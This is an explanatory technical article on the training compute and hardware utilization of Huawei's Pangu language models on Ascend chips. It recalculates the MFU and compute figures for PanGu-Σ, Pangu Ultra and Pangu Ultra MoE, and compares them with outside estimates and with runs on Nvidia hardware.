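# The scale and hardware utilization of Huawei's Pangu training runs on Ascend chips

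## What do parameter counts, training compute and utilization measure?

Pangu is a family of large language models that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, trains on its own Ascend chips. Huawei calls these chips neural processing units (NPUs) and uses them in place of GPUs. Its researchers have described several of the training runs in technical reports. Huawei trained PanGu-Σ (2023), which has 1.085 trillion parameters, on 512 Ascend chips in about 100 days. It trained Pangu Ultra (2025), which has 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 chips and reported that they did useful arithmetic at more than half of their maximum rate. Later models include Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) and openPangu-2.0 (2026). The reports are first-hand evidence of how much computing Chinese chips can deliver and how efficiently Huawei's engineers use them, but their main figures measure different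 things.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and nearly all of them are arranged in large matrices. To process a token, a chip multiplies a list of numbers representing that token by one matrix after another.

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A sparse model, or mixture of experts (MoE), contains many parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. Because only these are used, a sparse model with a trillion parameters can need less compute per token than a dense model a tenth of its size.

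Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on real numbers; FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. A simple rule gives the total to a good approximation, and it follows from what happens to a single parameter. In the forward pass, where the model computes its prediction of the next token, the chip multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations. The backward pass works out how to reduce the prediction error, and it needs two more multiply-and-add steps for each parameter. One computes how the error depends on the parameter itself, which determines the adjustment. The other computes how the error depends on the layer's input, which the calculation for the preceding layer requires. Four operations backward and two forward make six:

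**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens**

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the research group fills its database of AI models, derives the rule in the same way and also counts only the active experts of a sparse model. Counting all the parameters can imply that a cluster ran faster than its hardware allows. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system from Huawei and Zhejiang University that trained a sparse model of 505 billion parameters at 421,400 tokens per second. At six operations per token for each of the 505 billion parameters, the cluster would have been running at more than four times its maximum rate.

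The rule omits attention, the step in which the model combines information from different tokens. Attention multiplies intermediate results by one another rather than by parameters, so the parameter count doesn't reflect this work. The number of operations per token also grows with the length of the text. For a conventional dense layer, attention increases the six-operation count by a fraction of roughly *s*/(12*w*), where *s* is the text length in tokens and *w* is the layer's width (how many numbers represent each token). A model of width 12,288 training on 4,096-token texts needs about 3 percent more operations than the rule suggests, which hardly matters, but the difference can be significant for small models or long texts.

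*ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted every operation for several models on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Attention made up 26.5 percent of the total for a model with 130 million parameters, 18.8 percent at half a billion and 6.4 percent at 8 billion. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on sequences eight times as long would raise attention's share to about 35 percent.

### Model FLOPs utilization

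Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) compares the arithmetic a model requires with the most that the chips could theoretically do:

**MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak rate per chip)**

Tokens per second measures the throughput of the whole cluster. The peak rate is the highest FLOP/s the manufacturer claims for one chip in a given number format. Real runs fall well short of this peak because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30 to 50 percent.

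In a hypothetical run, 1,000 chips train a dense model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. Each chip has a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s (300 TFLOP/s). Each token requires 6 × 10 billion = 60 billion FLOP, so the whole run requires 6 × 10²² FLOP. If the cluster processes 2 million tokens per second, it performs 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s out of a combined peak of 3 × 10¹⁷, which is an MFU of 40 percent. At that rate, the run takes 500,000 seconds, a little under six days.

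The calculation also works in reverse. Multiplying 1,000 chips by 500,000 seconds, a peak of 300 TFLOP/s per chip and a utilization of 0.4 gives 6 × 10²² FLOP again. Outsiders can estimate training compute this way when a developer discloses how many chips it used and how long training took but not the number of training tokens, though they usually have to guess the utilization.

Nothing about the invented run needs to change for its utilization to come out differently. Suppose that attention adds 6 billion FLOP per token when each token is paired only with itself and earlier ones:

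| Operations in the count | FLOP per token | Peak per chip | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 60 billion | 300 TFLOP/s | 40% |
| Parameters and attention, counted by half | 66 billion | 300 TFLOP/s | 44% |
| Parameters and attention, counted in full | 72 billion | 300 TFLOP/s | 48% |
| Parameters, plus a repeated forward pass | 80 billion | 300 TFLOP/s | 53% |
| Parameters only, with a higher rated peak | 60 billion | 400 TFLOP/s | 30% |

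The two attention rows differ because of masking. A model that predicts the next token must not use later ones, so its attention is causal, and only *n*(*n*+1)/2 of the *n*² possible pairs of tokens in a text of length *n* are allowed. Efficient software skips most of the rest, but researchers have counted both with and without the masked pairs. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) identifies the treatment of attention as the most important discrepancy between published counting methods. The full count is right for a model whose attention runs in both directions, such as the diffusion language models in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), but for a causal model it includes work that the chips don't need to do.

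Counting recomputed operations also inflates the figure. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results after the forward pass and calculates them again during the backward pass. MFU properly excludes these repeats because the model's mathematics requires each operation only once. Some counts include them, such as the one in *MassAlloc Attention* (2026), which includes a matrix product that the backward pass of attention recalculates. This raises the count for ordinary attention by about a sixth.

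Utilization can also depend on which components are counted as part of the model. *Innata-0* (2026), on a system that generates video, reports two figures for a single run: 25.28 percent for the network in training alone, and 31.04 percent with a frozen component that must process the video first. Both figures exclude recomputation and padding.

To calculate utilization, Sun and colleagues weight the forward pass at 1 and the backward pass at 2, count causal attention at half, and include only the experts that each token activates. Their 505-billion-parameter run reached 19.1 percent utilization by this method. The software also recomputed 47 of the model's 51 layers, and including that work would raise the figure to roughly 25 percent.

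### The peak rates of the Ascend 910 family

The denominator is harder to determine for Ascend chips than for most because Huawei has sold three generations under almost the same name. Huawei launched the original Ascend 910 in 2019 with a rating of 256 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the format relevant to these runs (Huawei, 2019). The Ascend 910B appeared in technical documents in 2022. The Ascend 910C joins two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) dates the 910C to 2024 but calls it "Ascend 910". A newer family, the Ascend 950, went on sale in 2026.

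CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found five models of the first generation and at least four of the second. One of the first-generation models is confusingly named the "Ascend 910 B", with a space. The ratings below are Huawei's launch figure, CSET's figure, the 910B2 rating in *MindVL* (2025) and the 910C rating in *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

| Chip | Matrix cores | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) |
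|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910, at launch | 32 | 256 |
| Ascend 910, fastest model | 30–32 | 320 |
| Ascend 910B1 | 25, later 24 | 400 |
| Ascend 910B2 | 24 | 376 |
| Ascend 910B3 | 20 | 313 |
| Ascend 910B4 | 20 | 280 |
| Ascend 910C, one die | 25 | 379 |
| Ascend 910C, both dies | 50 | 758 |

A report that names only "the 910B" therefore doesn't give enough information to calculate utilization. A chip that sustains 160 TFLOP/s is running at 40 percent of peak if it is a 910B1, 51 percent if it is a 910B3 and 57 percent if it is a 910B4. The 910C may vary too, since the CloudMatrix384 paper gives each die 24 matrix cores, not 25.

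The ratings also differ in what they include. An Ascend core has a matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic, and smaller vector units for simpler operations. CSET found that Huawei counted only the matrix units in the first generation's peak rating but included the vector units in the second's. The fastest 910B is rated 80 TFLOP/s higher than the fastest 910. CSET attributes 20 TFLOP/s of that difference to the change in counting, 20 to an extra vector unit in each core and 40 to a faster clock.

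CSET reproduces the 910B ratings by multiplying 8,704 operations per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. For 20 cores at 1.8 GHz, this gives the 910B3's rating of 313 TFLOP/s. Xue and colleagues list a 20-core 910B at 294.9 TFLOP/s for the matrix units alone, which matches the same formula with 8,192 operations per cycle.

This probably explains why the peak of about 353 TFLOP/s in *HyperParallel-FSDP* matches no rating in the table. Sun and colleagues do not quote a rated peak for their Ascend chips, but derived this one from the TFLOP/s and MFU in their training logs. 24 cores at 1.8 GHz give a peak of 376 TFLOP/s with the vector units and 354 without them, so the logging software seems to have used a matrix-only peak. The difference is small but not negligible, since a run at 50 percent of 354 TFLOP/s is at only 47 percent of 376.

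Ambiguity in the word "chip" can cause a larger error. Sun and colleagues describe 353 TFLOP/s as a per-chip peak, but their large run reached 67.43 TFLOP/s per die at 19.1 percent utilization. Since 67.43 ÷ 0.191 is 353, the peak must be for one die. Dividing the combined throughput of both dies in a 910C by that peak would double the calculated utilization.

### What utilization leaves out

MFU is a good measure of how well software and networking keep a given set of chips busy. Sun and colleagues trained a dense model of about 7 billion parameters on 128 Ascend dies, reaching 35.65 percent MFU with the widely used Megatron software and 48.02 percent with their own system. They used the same peak rate for both, so the comparison does not depend on which peak rate is correct.

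Utilization does not show how fast the chips are. At 48.02 percent of a 353 TFLOP/s peak, each Ascend die in that experiment delivered about 170 TFLOP/s. The video run in *Innata-0* reached 25.28 percent utilization by its narrower count. Its GPUs have a peak of 989 TFLOP/s, so each delivered about 250 TFLOP/s, nearly 50 percent more than each Ascend die.

A published MFU also usually excludes the time a run loses to crashes and restarts, because engineers tend to measure it while training is going smoothly. The 19.1 percent figure for the 505-billion-parameter model comes from 21 consecutive training steps of about 7.5 seconds each, less than three minutes in all. If the hypothetical cluster above were idle for a tenth of the time, its engineers could still report 40 percent from a period without interruptions, but the average over the whole period would be 36 percent. For a run that lasts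 months, the average is more useful for estimating what a cluster can produce.

Utilization does not measure the quality of the resulting model, which He and colleagues tested separately. They had AI agents write training software for particular models and chips, then compared it with established software. On 32 Ascend devices, the new code trained a model of 1 billion parameters at 37.0 percent utilization, against 33.6 percent for Huawei's MindSpeed. Training was faster, but the model was no better. The two versions finished with almost identical prediction errors, 1.3227 and 1.3226, and averaged 38.22 on eight benchmarks with the new code and 38.90 with MindSpeed. A dense model would have shown the same MFU on worthless training text, because the chips perform the same multiplications whatever the tokens are.

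## How did Huawei train a trillion-parameter model on 512 chips?

In March 2023, Huawei reported training the sparse model PanGu-Σ on 329 billion tokens with 512 Ascend 910 chips, eight in each of 64 servers (Ren, Wang and colleagues, *PanGu-Σ*, 2023). Huawei had already used up to 2,048 chips of the same type to train a dense model with 207 billion parameters (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, *PanGu-α*, 2021).

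The main obstacle was memory, since each chip had only 32 GB. Adam, a standard optimizer, or algorithm for adjusting parameters, needs about 16 bytes per parameter. The parameter takes two bytes, and its gradient, which indicates how to adjust it, takes another two. The other twelve hold the optimizer state, which consists of a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages of past gradients. A trillion parameters therefore need about 16 TB, roughly the total memory of 512 chips. Ren and colleagues estimated that intermediate results and communication buffers would push the total above 32 TB, which would take more than 1,000 chips. A sparse design doesn't reduce this requirement, because the system has to store every expert whether or not a token uses it.

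Huawei made the model fit by moving most of this data into the servers' ordinary memory. That made training very slow, so the company also kept most of the experts unused at any given time.

### Random Routed Experts

PanGu-Σ started from the 13-billion-parameter version of PanGu-α. Zeng and colleagues had trained that model for 84,000 steps, each with 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 88 billion tokens. Its prediction error was still falling when they stopped. Ren and colleagues kept the model's 40 layers and width of 5,120, and left the lower 32 layers dense. In each of the top eight layers, they replaced the feed-forward network, the pair of matrices that processes each token after attention, with 640 experts that each began as a copy of that network.

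Each expert consists of two matrices of 5,120 by 20,480 numbers, or about 210 million parameters. Eight layers have 640 experts each, for a total of 1.07 trillion parameters, and the rest of the model adds about 11 billion. But a token passes through only one expert in each of those layers, and that expert is the same size as the original network. Processing a token therefore takes about as much computation as it does in a dense model with 13 billion parameters.

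Most sparse models learn which expert should receive which token. PanGu-Σ instead uses a fixed random table, a scheme Ren and colleagues call Random Routed Experts. They sorted the training text into 40 domains and gave each domain its own group of experts. The four large domains were Chinese, English, a mixture of the two, and code. The other 36 included more natural and programming languages, finance, law and poetry. Before training, the software shuffled the vocabulary separately for each layer and domain, then divided it evenly among the domain's experts. A given token in Chinese text therefore always goes to the same expert in a given layer, regardless of the sentence's meaning.

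Assigning tokens to experts with a fixed table removes the need to train a router. It also reduces communication between chips, because experts in different domains don't exchange tokens. Engineers can extract the experts for one domain and deploy them as a smaller model with about 38 billion parameters, a size consistent with 16 experts per domain in each layer. But the table can't learn which expert suits a token, and dividing the vocabulary evenly among experts doesn't guarantee that they do equal work, since some tokens are far more common than others.

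The domains also received very unequal amounts of text. The four large ones accounted for about 304 billion of the 329 billion tokens, leaving about 25 billion for the 36 small ones. If every domain had 16 experts per layer, the small domains held about 970 billion parameters, so roughly nine-tenths of the model's parameters learned from less than a tenth of its training text.

### Expert Computation and Storage Separation

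Each server had 750 GB of host memory, the memory attached to its central processor (CPU). Storing the optimizer states there let the model fit on the cluster, but Ren and colleagues found training unacceptably slow. At every step, gradients and updated values for the entire model had to cross the slow connection between the chips and the host, and the CPUs had to update every parameter.

Huawei's remedy, Expert Computation and Storage Separation, processes only the experts that a training step needs. The software looks up which experts the current text requires and copies their parameters from the host to the chips. The chips calculate the gradients and send them back to the host, where the CPUs update only those experts. If a tenth of the experts are active, the work falls to about a tenth.

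That proportion applied to the first of two training stages, when only the experts in the four large domains were active. If every domain had the same number of experts, these were 64 of the 640 in each layer. Each step covered about half a million tokens, so nearly every expert in an active domain must have received some. The saving therefore came from leaving whole domains idle, and it would have shrunk in the second stage, when all 40 domains took part.

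Ren and colleagues report a throughput of 69,905 tokens per second, 6.3 times their baseline. They describe the baseline in one place as a model with the same settings but an ordinary mixture-of-experts design, and in another as PanGu-Σ with plain offloading to the host. They are also inconsistent about whether the gain came from the new method alone or from all their optimizations together. Either way, they compare their system with a slow version of Huawei's own. The baseline works out to about 11,000 tokens per second, and the run would have taken 343 days at that speed.

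### Training compute and utilization

Ren and colleagues give neither the training compute nor the utilization, but both can be calculated. At six operations per active parameter per token, training 13.1 billion active parameters on 329 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. The earlier training of the original PanGu-α model took roughly another 0.7 × 10²² FLOP. The utilization figures below use Huawei's launch rating of 256 TFLOP/s per chip. Those in brackets use 320 TFLOP/s, which CSET gives for the fastest version of the chip.

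| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 69,905 tokens/s | Reported |
| MFU at that throughput | 4.2% (3.4%) | Calculated |
| Time for 329 billion tokens at that throughput | 54 days | Calculated |
| Length of the run | About 100 days | Reported |
| Average MFU over 100 days | 2.3% (1.8%) | Calculated |

Even the higher figure is very low. The closest comparison is CodeGeeX, a dense 13-billion-parameter model for writing code. Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2023) trained it in 2022 on 1,536 Ascend 910 chips, also using MindSpore, Huawei's training software. Their cluster initially processed 24.2 billion tokens a day, an MFU of about 6 percent, and optimization raised this to 54.3 billion, or about 12 percent. So the early Ascend software was inefficient even with a conventional model. But at the higher rate, each chip processed three times as many tokens per second as in the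 PanGu-Σ run, with nearly the same amount of computation per token.

Moving and updating the experts probably explains much of that difference. A PanGu-Σ step took 7.5 seconds, against about 47 seconds for the baseline. If the whole improvement came from handling a tenth as many experts, expert handling took about 44 of the original 47 seconds and 4.4 of the final 7.5. A step that took only the remaining 3.1 seconds would have an MFU of about 10 percent, close to CodeGeeX's. This estimate is rough, and the two runs differed in other ways. For example, CodeGeeX processed four times as many tokens per chip in each step, which gave the chips more arithmetic to do between updates. Sparse models can run more efficiently than this on Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reported an MFU of 30.0 percent for a sparse model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of them.

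At the reported speed, the run should have taken 54 days, but it took about 100, and the reason is less clear. The reported throughput exactly matches a 7.5-second step, so it may describe a typical step when training was going well. Crashes and restarts could account for some of the remaining time. Each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's state) was about 10 TB, and Ren and colleagues had to stagger the uploads because sending everything at once saturated the network and made training fail.

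The second stage may have been slower too. If the first 304 billion tokens ran at full speed and the last 25 billion at the baseline speed, training would have taken about 76 days. That is still less than 100 days, although the second stage could have included more of the tokens than this assumes.

CodeGeeX shows a similar gap. Even at the slower of its two speeds, training on 850 billion tokens would have taken 35 days, but Zheng and colleagues needed two months. Long runs on early Ascend clusters may have lost a lot of time.

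### Errors in outside estimates

Applying the rule of six operations per parameter per token to the headline figure of 1.085 trillion parameters gives a training compute of 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 80 times too high. The error is easy to catch because the cluster would have had to run at 189 percent of its peak for all 100 days.

The other shortcut, multiplying chips by days and assuming 30 percent utilization, gives 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP. This is about 13 times too high, but not obviously wrong.

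Epoch AI made an estimate of this second kind. Its table *Compute-intensive models* lists PanGu-Σ at 4.67 × 10²³ FLOP, based on 512 chips running for 100 days at 33 percent of 320 TFLOP/s. That is 18 times the count from active parameters, and it would be right only if each token used about 237 billion parameters. In the accompanying note, Epoch AI rejects the six-operation rule because the model is sparse, but the rule works with active parameters, and Epoch AI's own guidelines recommend such a count over an assumed utilization.

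Epoch AI also marks the entry "Confident", which it defines as a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of three. Its guidelines allow that rating when the assumed utilization is in the typical range, but PanGu-Σ's utilization was far below that range. Epoch AI includes a base model's compute in its totals, but adding PanGu-α's share only reduces the discrepancy to a factor of 14.

The error makes PanGu-Σ look comparable to LLaMA-65B, which Meta released a month earlier. *Compute-intensive models* lists LLaMA-65B at 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta trained it on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips for 21 days, or about 43,000 chip-days. Huawei used about 51,000 chip-days on hardware with a broadly similar peak rate, but performed about a twentieth as many operations.

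### What the results were worth in 2023

Ren and colleagues compared PanGu-Σ with ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a dense model with 260 billion parameters from the Chinese company Baidu. They tested PanGu-Σ on 16 Chinese datasets without giving it worked examples. It did better on 11 and averaged 64.62 points, compared with 60.66 for ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Nearly all of that lead came from four datasets that involve filling in missing words or sentences. On the other 12, the average difference was about 0.3 points.

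PanGu-Σ's English results were weaker than its average makes them look. It averaged 64.62 on eight tasks, while the 13-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, averaged 57.2. But GPT-3 scored higher on six of the eight. A zero on a yes-or-no task pulled its average down sharply. Guessing should get a good share of those answers right, so the zero probably reflects the test format more than the model's ability.

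These scores were reasonable evidence that Huawei could train a competitive Chinese-language model with its own chips and software, but Huawei ran the tests itself and did not release the model for others to check. The scores were also little evidence of China's ability to manufacture chips, because the Taiwanese company TSMC had made the first-generation Ascend 910, as CSET notes.

Clark (2023), in *Import AI 322*, a newsletter on AI research, called the model "less impressive than it sounds" and suspected that it had been trained on too little text. DeepMind had found in 2022 that many large models were undertrained, and its own Chinchilla model used about 20 tokens per parameter. Clark reasoned that, by that standard, a trillion parameters would need several trillion tokens, though he said he might be missing something. PanGu-Σ had about 25 tokens per active parameter, which seems adequate.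 Neither count quite fits a sparse model, because each expert is trained only on the tokens it receives. The large domains had about 76 billion tokens each, but the small ones averaged only 0.7 billion, so most of the experts probably were trained on too little text, as Clark suspected.

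## How did Pangu Ultra pass 50 percent utilization, and can the figure be checked?

The chips that trained PanGu-Σ ran at about 4 percent of their peak rate. Two years later, Huawei reported an MFU of more than 50 percent for Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters and 94 layers. Huawei trained the model on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips, each with 64 GB of memory. The technical report, *Pangu Ultra* (2025), covers the engineering in some detail but omits the measurements needed to recalculate the MFU.

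A dense model is much easier to run efficiently than PanGu-Σ was, because engineers know in advance how much work each chip will have and there are no idle experts to store or move. The difficulty is splitting the work among thousands of chips without leaving them waiting for one another.

### Splitting the model across the cluster

Huawei split the work in three ways at once. Tensor parallelism divides each matrix among the eight chips in a server, which exchange partial results several times per layer over fast internal links. Pipeline parallelism divides the layers into eight consecutive stages and gives each stage to a different server. Servers pass on only the output of each stage, so the network between them can be slower. Data parallelism runs 128 copies of this arrangement on different text and combines their gradients after each step. Each copy uses 8 × 8 = 64 chips, so the 128 copies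 use all 8,192.

This split also solved the memory problem that had slowed PanGu-Σ. At 16 bytes per parameter, one copy of Pangu Ultra needs about 2.2 TB, or 34 GB per chip. Most of that is optimizer state, which would be identical in all 128 copies. Huawei used ZeRO, a method in which each copy stores only a share of that state. If ZeRO divided all of the optimizer state, each chip needed less than 9 GB, leaving most of its memory for intermediate results.

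### Shrinking the pipeline bubble

The last stage of a pipeline can't start until the first piece of text has passed through the seven stages before it. At the end of the step, the stages fall idle again while the last gradients work their way back. This waiting time is the pipeline bubble. Engineers reduce it by cutting each copy's text into micro-batches, so that one stage can process the second micro-batch while the next stage processes the first. With *p* stages and *n* micro-batches, each chip works for *n* periods and waits for *p* − 1:

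**idle share = (*p* − 1) ÷ (*p* − 1 + *n*)**

For most of the run, each step covered 2,048 sequences, or 16 per copy of the model. If each sequence was one micro-batch, chips in an eight-stage pipeline would be idle for 7/23 of the time, or about 30.4 percent, which agrees with Huawei's figure of 30.45 percent. On a larger cluster with twice as many copies and the same 2,048 sequences, each copy would have eight micro-batches, and its chips would be idle 47 percent of the time.

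Huawei gave each server six small groups of layers, called virtual stages, instead of one large group. Each micro-batch then goes around the eight servers six times, spending a sixth as long at each server per pass. The last server therefore waits 7/6 periods for its first work instead of 7. The idle share becomes (7/6) ÷ (7/6 + 16), or 6.8 percent, which again matches Huawei's figure. Other things being equal, this raises throughput by about a third, although the servers have to pass on results six times as often.

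The 6.8 percent applies to steps of 2,048 sequences, which covered about 10 trillion of the 13.2 trillion tokens. Huawei began with 1,024 sequences per step, for which the same formula gives 12.7 percent. These smaller batches would have lengthened the whole run by about 1 percent. In the final phase, on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, each step had 96 sequences, fewer than the 128 model copies, so Huawei must have divided the cluster differently by then.

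### From 43 to 52 percent

With the interleaved pipeline and balanced stages, the cluster reached an MFU of about 43 percent. Most of the remaining work went into kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip. Fusing several operations into one kernel reduces memory access and waiting.

One fused kernel, MC2, combines matrix multiplication with the communication that tensor parallelism requires. Normally a chip must collect its inputs from the other seven chips before it multiplies, then combine its outputs with theirs. MC2 splits the multiplication and the communication into small pieces, so the chip can multiply one piece while another is in transit.

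Another kernel handles attention. Huawei packed several documents into each training sequence and prevented tokens in one document from attending to tokens in another. This would normally require a separate mask, a table of permitted token pairs, for every sequence. The kernel instead builds each mask from a single 2,048 by 2,048 template and the document lengths. Huawei also fused smaller operations, such as normalization and adding up gradients.

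Together, these changes raised MFU to over 52 percent. The gain is 9 percentage points, or about 21 percent in relative terms, though Huawei describes it as a 9 percent relative improvement. Since the chips were idle for 6.8 percent of the time, they must have averaged about 56 percent of peak the rest of the time.

Huawei also normalized each layer's output, with a scale that starts smaller in deeper models, and started training with unusually small parameter values. It reports no sudden jumps in prediction error during the run. Such jumps can reduce efficiency by forcing engineers to return to an earlier checkpoint and discard work.

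### Testing the claim

The reported size of the run is consistent with other published figures. The model's published dimensions give about 134 billion parameters, close to the stated 135 billion. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Huawei puts this at about 29 percent of the compute for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives 28 percent. These checks confirm only the number of parameters and tokens, not how fast the chips ran.

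It also doesn't show that Huawei got more from each operation than Meta did, although Pangu Ultra's base model scored higher than Llama on 26 of 28 benchmarks. Some of the gaps are too large to take at face value. On RACE-High, a reading test, Pangu Ultra scored 97 and the three other models scored between 50 and 57. On DROP, which also tests reading, Pangu Ultra scored 61 and Llama scored 86. Differences in test format or training data probably explain part of these gaps.

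The utilization figure is harder to test because Huawei gives no throughput, running time, peak rate or exact chip model for the run. Working backward from the figure gives an implied running time. The table shows how long 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP and each step of 2,048 sequences would take on 8,192 chips at 52 percent of each 910B rating.

| Chip | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Whole run | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
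| Ascend 910B4 | 280 | 104 days | 5.7 s |
| Ascend 910B3 | 313 | 93 days | 5.1 s |
| Ascend 910B2 | 376 | 77 days | 4.2 s |
| Ascend 910B1 | 400 | 73 days | 4.0 s |

CSET found that the 910B4 appears to have only 32 GB of memory, which rules it out. With the other three chips, the run would take between 73 and 93 days without interruptions. Those durations are all reasonable for a run of this size, so the calculation neither refutes nor confirms the claim. The chip model and the duration of a single step would have been enough to recalculate the MFU.

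How attention is counted makes little difference for a model this wide. Leaving it out would lower the utilization figure from 52 percent to about 50, or to 48.5 if Huawei had included masked pairs.

Tests by CTyun, China Telecom's cloud service, make the figure look high but possible. For an unnamed model on Ascend chips, MFU fell from 47.8 percent on 1,024 chips to 46.2 percent on 6,144 and 43.1 percent on 9,216. These results are close to what Huawei had before it fused the kernels. CTyun, too, may overstate MFU. It reported 44.2 percent for Llama 3.1 405B on 1,152 Ascend 910B2 chips, at 62 tokens per second per chip. At that speed, counting only the computation from parameters gives 40 percent, and adding attention in full gives less than 42.

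### Why the sparse model ran at 30 percent

Pangu Ultra MoE, the sparse model that followed, uses 39 billion of its 718 billion parameters for each token. Huawei raised the model's MFU from 18.9 percent on about 4,000 chips to 30.0 percent on about 6,000, still well below the dense model's MFU.

Communication is one reason. Each sparse layer has 256 experts spread across different chips. A learned router picks eight of them for each token, while a ninth expert processes every token. In both the forward and backward passes of every sparse layer, the chips have to send tokens to the selected experts and then collect the results. This is called all-to-all traffic, because any chip in the group may have tokens for any other. Each token also requires less than a third as much arithmetic as in Pangu Ultra, so the chips have less computation to do while data is in transit.

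Uneven loads are the other reason. The router sends more tokens to some experts than to others, and the whole group of chips must wait for the busiest one. If that chip has 50 percent more tokens than average, the group wastes a third of its capacity. Developers can cap the load and let surplus tokens skip the expert. When Huawei tried a cap of 1.5 times the average, about 8 percent of tokens in the 718-billion-parameter model went over it, and a smaller model trained this way learned less well. Huawei therefore kept every token and used software that predicted from recent steps which experts would be busy, then moved experts between chips to even out the load. This raised MFU by about 10 percent in relative terms.

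*Pangu Ultra MoE* also breaks down the rise in MFU from 18.9 to 30.0 percent. The two largest gains were about 16 percent each in relative terms. One came from recomputing fewer intermediate results and moving some to the servers' memory instead. The other came mostly from fixing a bottleneck in the servers' CPUs, which had been issuing instructions too slowly to keep the chips busy. Overlapping communication with computation added 11 percent, and fused kernels added 6 percent.

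Huawei had also designed the model to suit the hardware. It simulated around 10,000 configurations on the Ascend 910B and chose one with high throughput, so a model designed without regard to the chip would probably do worse.

### Recalculating the 30 percent

For this run, Huawei reports a throughput of 1.46 million tokens per second and a step time of 17.2 seconds, which are consistent with the rest of the setup. Each copy of the model used 8-way tensor parallelism and 16 pipeline stages, or 128 chips, so 6,144 chips hold 48 copies. Huawei reports an idle share of 18.98 percent before interleaving and 10.49 percent with two virtual stages per chip. Both values require 64 micro-batches. At two sequences per micro-batch, each step processed 128 sequences per copy, or 6,144 in total. If each sequence had 4,096 tokens, a step covered 25.2 million tokens, and dividing by 17.2 seconds gives 1.46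 million per second.

The reported MFU of 30.0 percent implies a peak far below the rating of any 910B. At six operations per token for each of the 39 billion active parameters, each chip performed about 56 TFLOP/s, which is 30.0 percent of a peak of only 185 TFLOP/s. The earlier configuration, which processed 0.61 million tokens per second on about 4,000 chips, gives almost the same peak, so Huawei evidently used the same method for both.

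Counting the computation for attention narrows the gap. Pangu Ultra MoE uses an attention design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 128 heads that each compare tokens separately. The figures in the table rest on the assumption that these heads have the same dimensions as those in DeepSeek-V3.

| Operations in the count | FLOP per token | Peak implied by 30.0% | MFU if the peak is 313 TFLOP/s |
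|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters only | 234 billion | 185 TFLOP/s | 18% |
| With attention, counted by half | 265 billion | 210 TFLOP/s | 20% |
| With attention, counted in full | 295 billion | 234 TFLOP/s | 22% |
| With full attention and a repeated forward pass | 394 billion | 312 TFLOP/s | 30% |

Even with attention counted in full, the implied peak is well below 313 TFLOP/s, the lowest rating of a 64 GB 910B. Adding a complete second forward pass makes the two figures match almost exactly, but this could be a coincidence. Huawei had stopped recomputing whole layers by then, so that count would include work the chips no longer did. Huawei may also have used a lower peak than the rated one. A standard count against the rated peak gives a utilization of about 20 percent, or 17 percent if the chips were 910B2s.

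This also casts some doubt on the dense model's figure, because Huawei trained both models with the same software, MindSpeed and Megatron, and might have calculated utilization the same way. If Pangu Ultra's 52 percent included masked attention and a repeated forward pass, the standard figure would be about 38 percent, and the run would have taken over 40 percent longer than the estimates above. There is no direct evidence that the figure included them, but a throughput figure would have settled the question.

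Huawei later claimed that MFU for the sparse model had risen from 30 to 41 percent, according to Zhao (2025) in *华为揭秘国产算力+国产模型的全流程自主可控训练实践*, a late-May article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. The article credits better overlap of communication and computation, better memory management and a more even division of attention work. It describes the cluster as having ten thousand chips, compared with about 6,000 in the technical report. It gives no throughput, but by the same accounting, 41 percent MFU on 6,144 chips would require about 2 million tokens per second. Huawei's October announcement of the model's open release, *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025), confirms the parameter counts and the use of Ascend chips but includes no utilization figure.

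### Comparison with Nvidia chips

Taken at face value, Pangu Ultra's utilization is higher than the 38 to 43 percent that Meta reported in 2024 for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model trained on 8,192 to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *Tessera* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a recent comparison for sparse models. It describes a training system that Alibaba uses for its Qwen models, which reached 39 percent on a trillion-parameter model, on clusters of 4,096 to 12,288 GPUs, presumably Nvidia's. The system was 20 to 33 percent faster than Alibaba's previous software, which suggests that the older software reached about 29 to 33 percent on a model of that size.

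By the reported figures, Huawei was ahead on dense models and roughly level on sparse ones, but Epoch AI argued in 2026 that Nvidia chips reach higher utilization because their software is more mature. The recalculated 20 percent for Pangu Ultra MoE supports Epoch AI, at least for sparse training in early 2025. The evidence for dense models is weaker on both sides, since Huawei's 52 percent may be based on a different count from Meta's.

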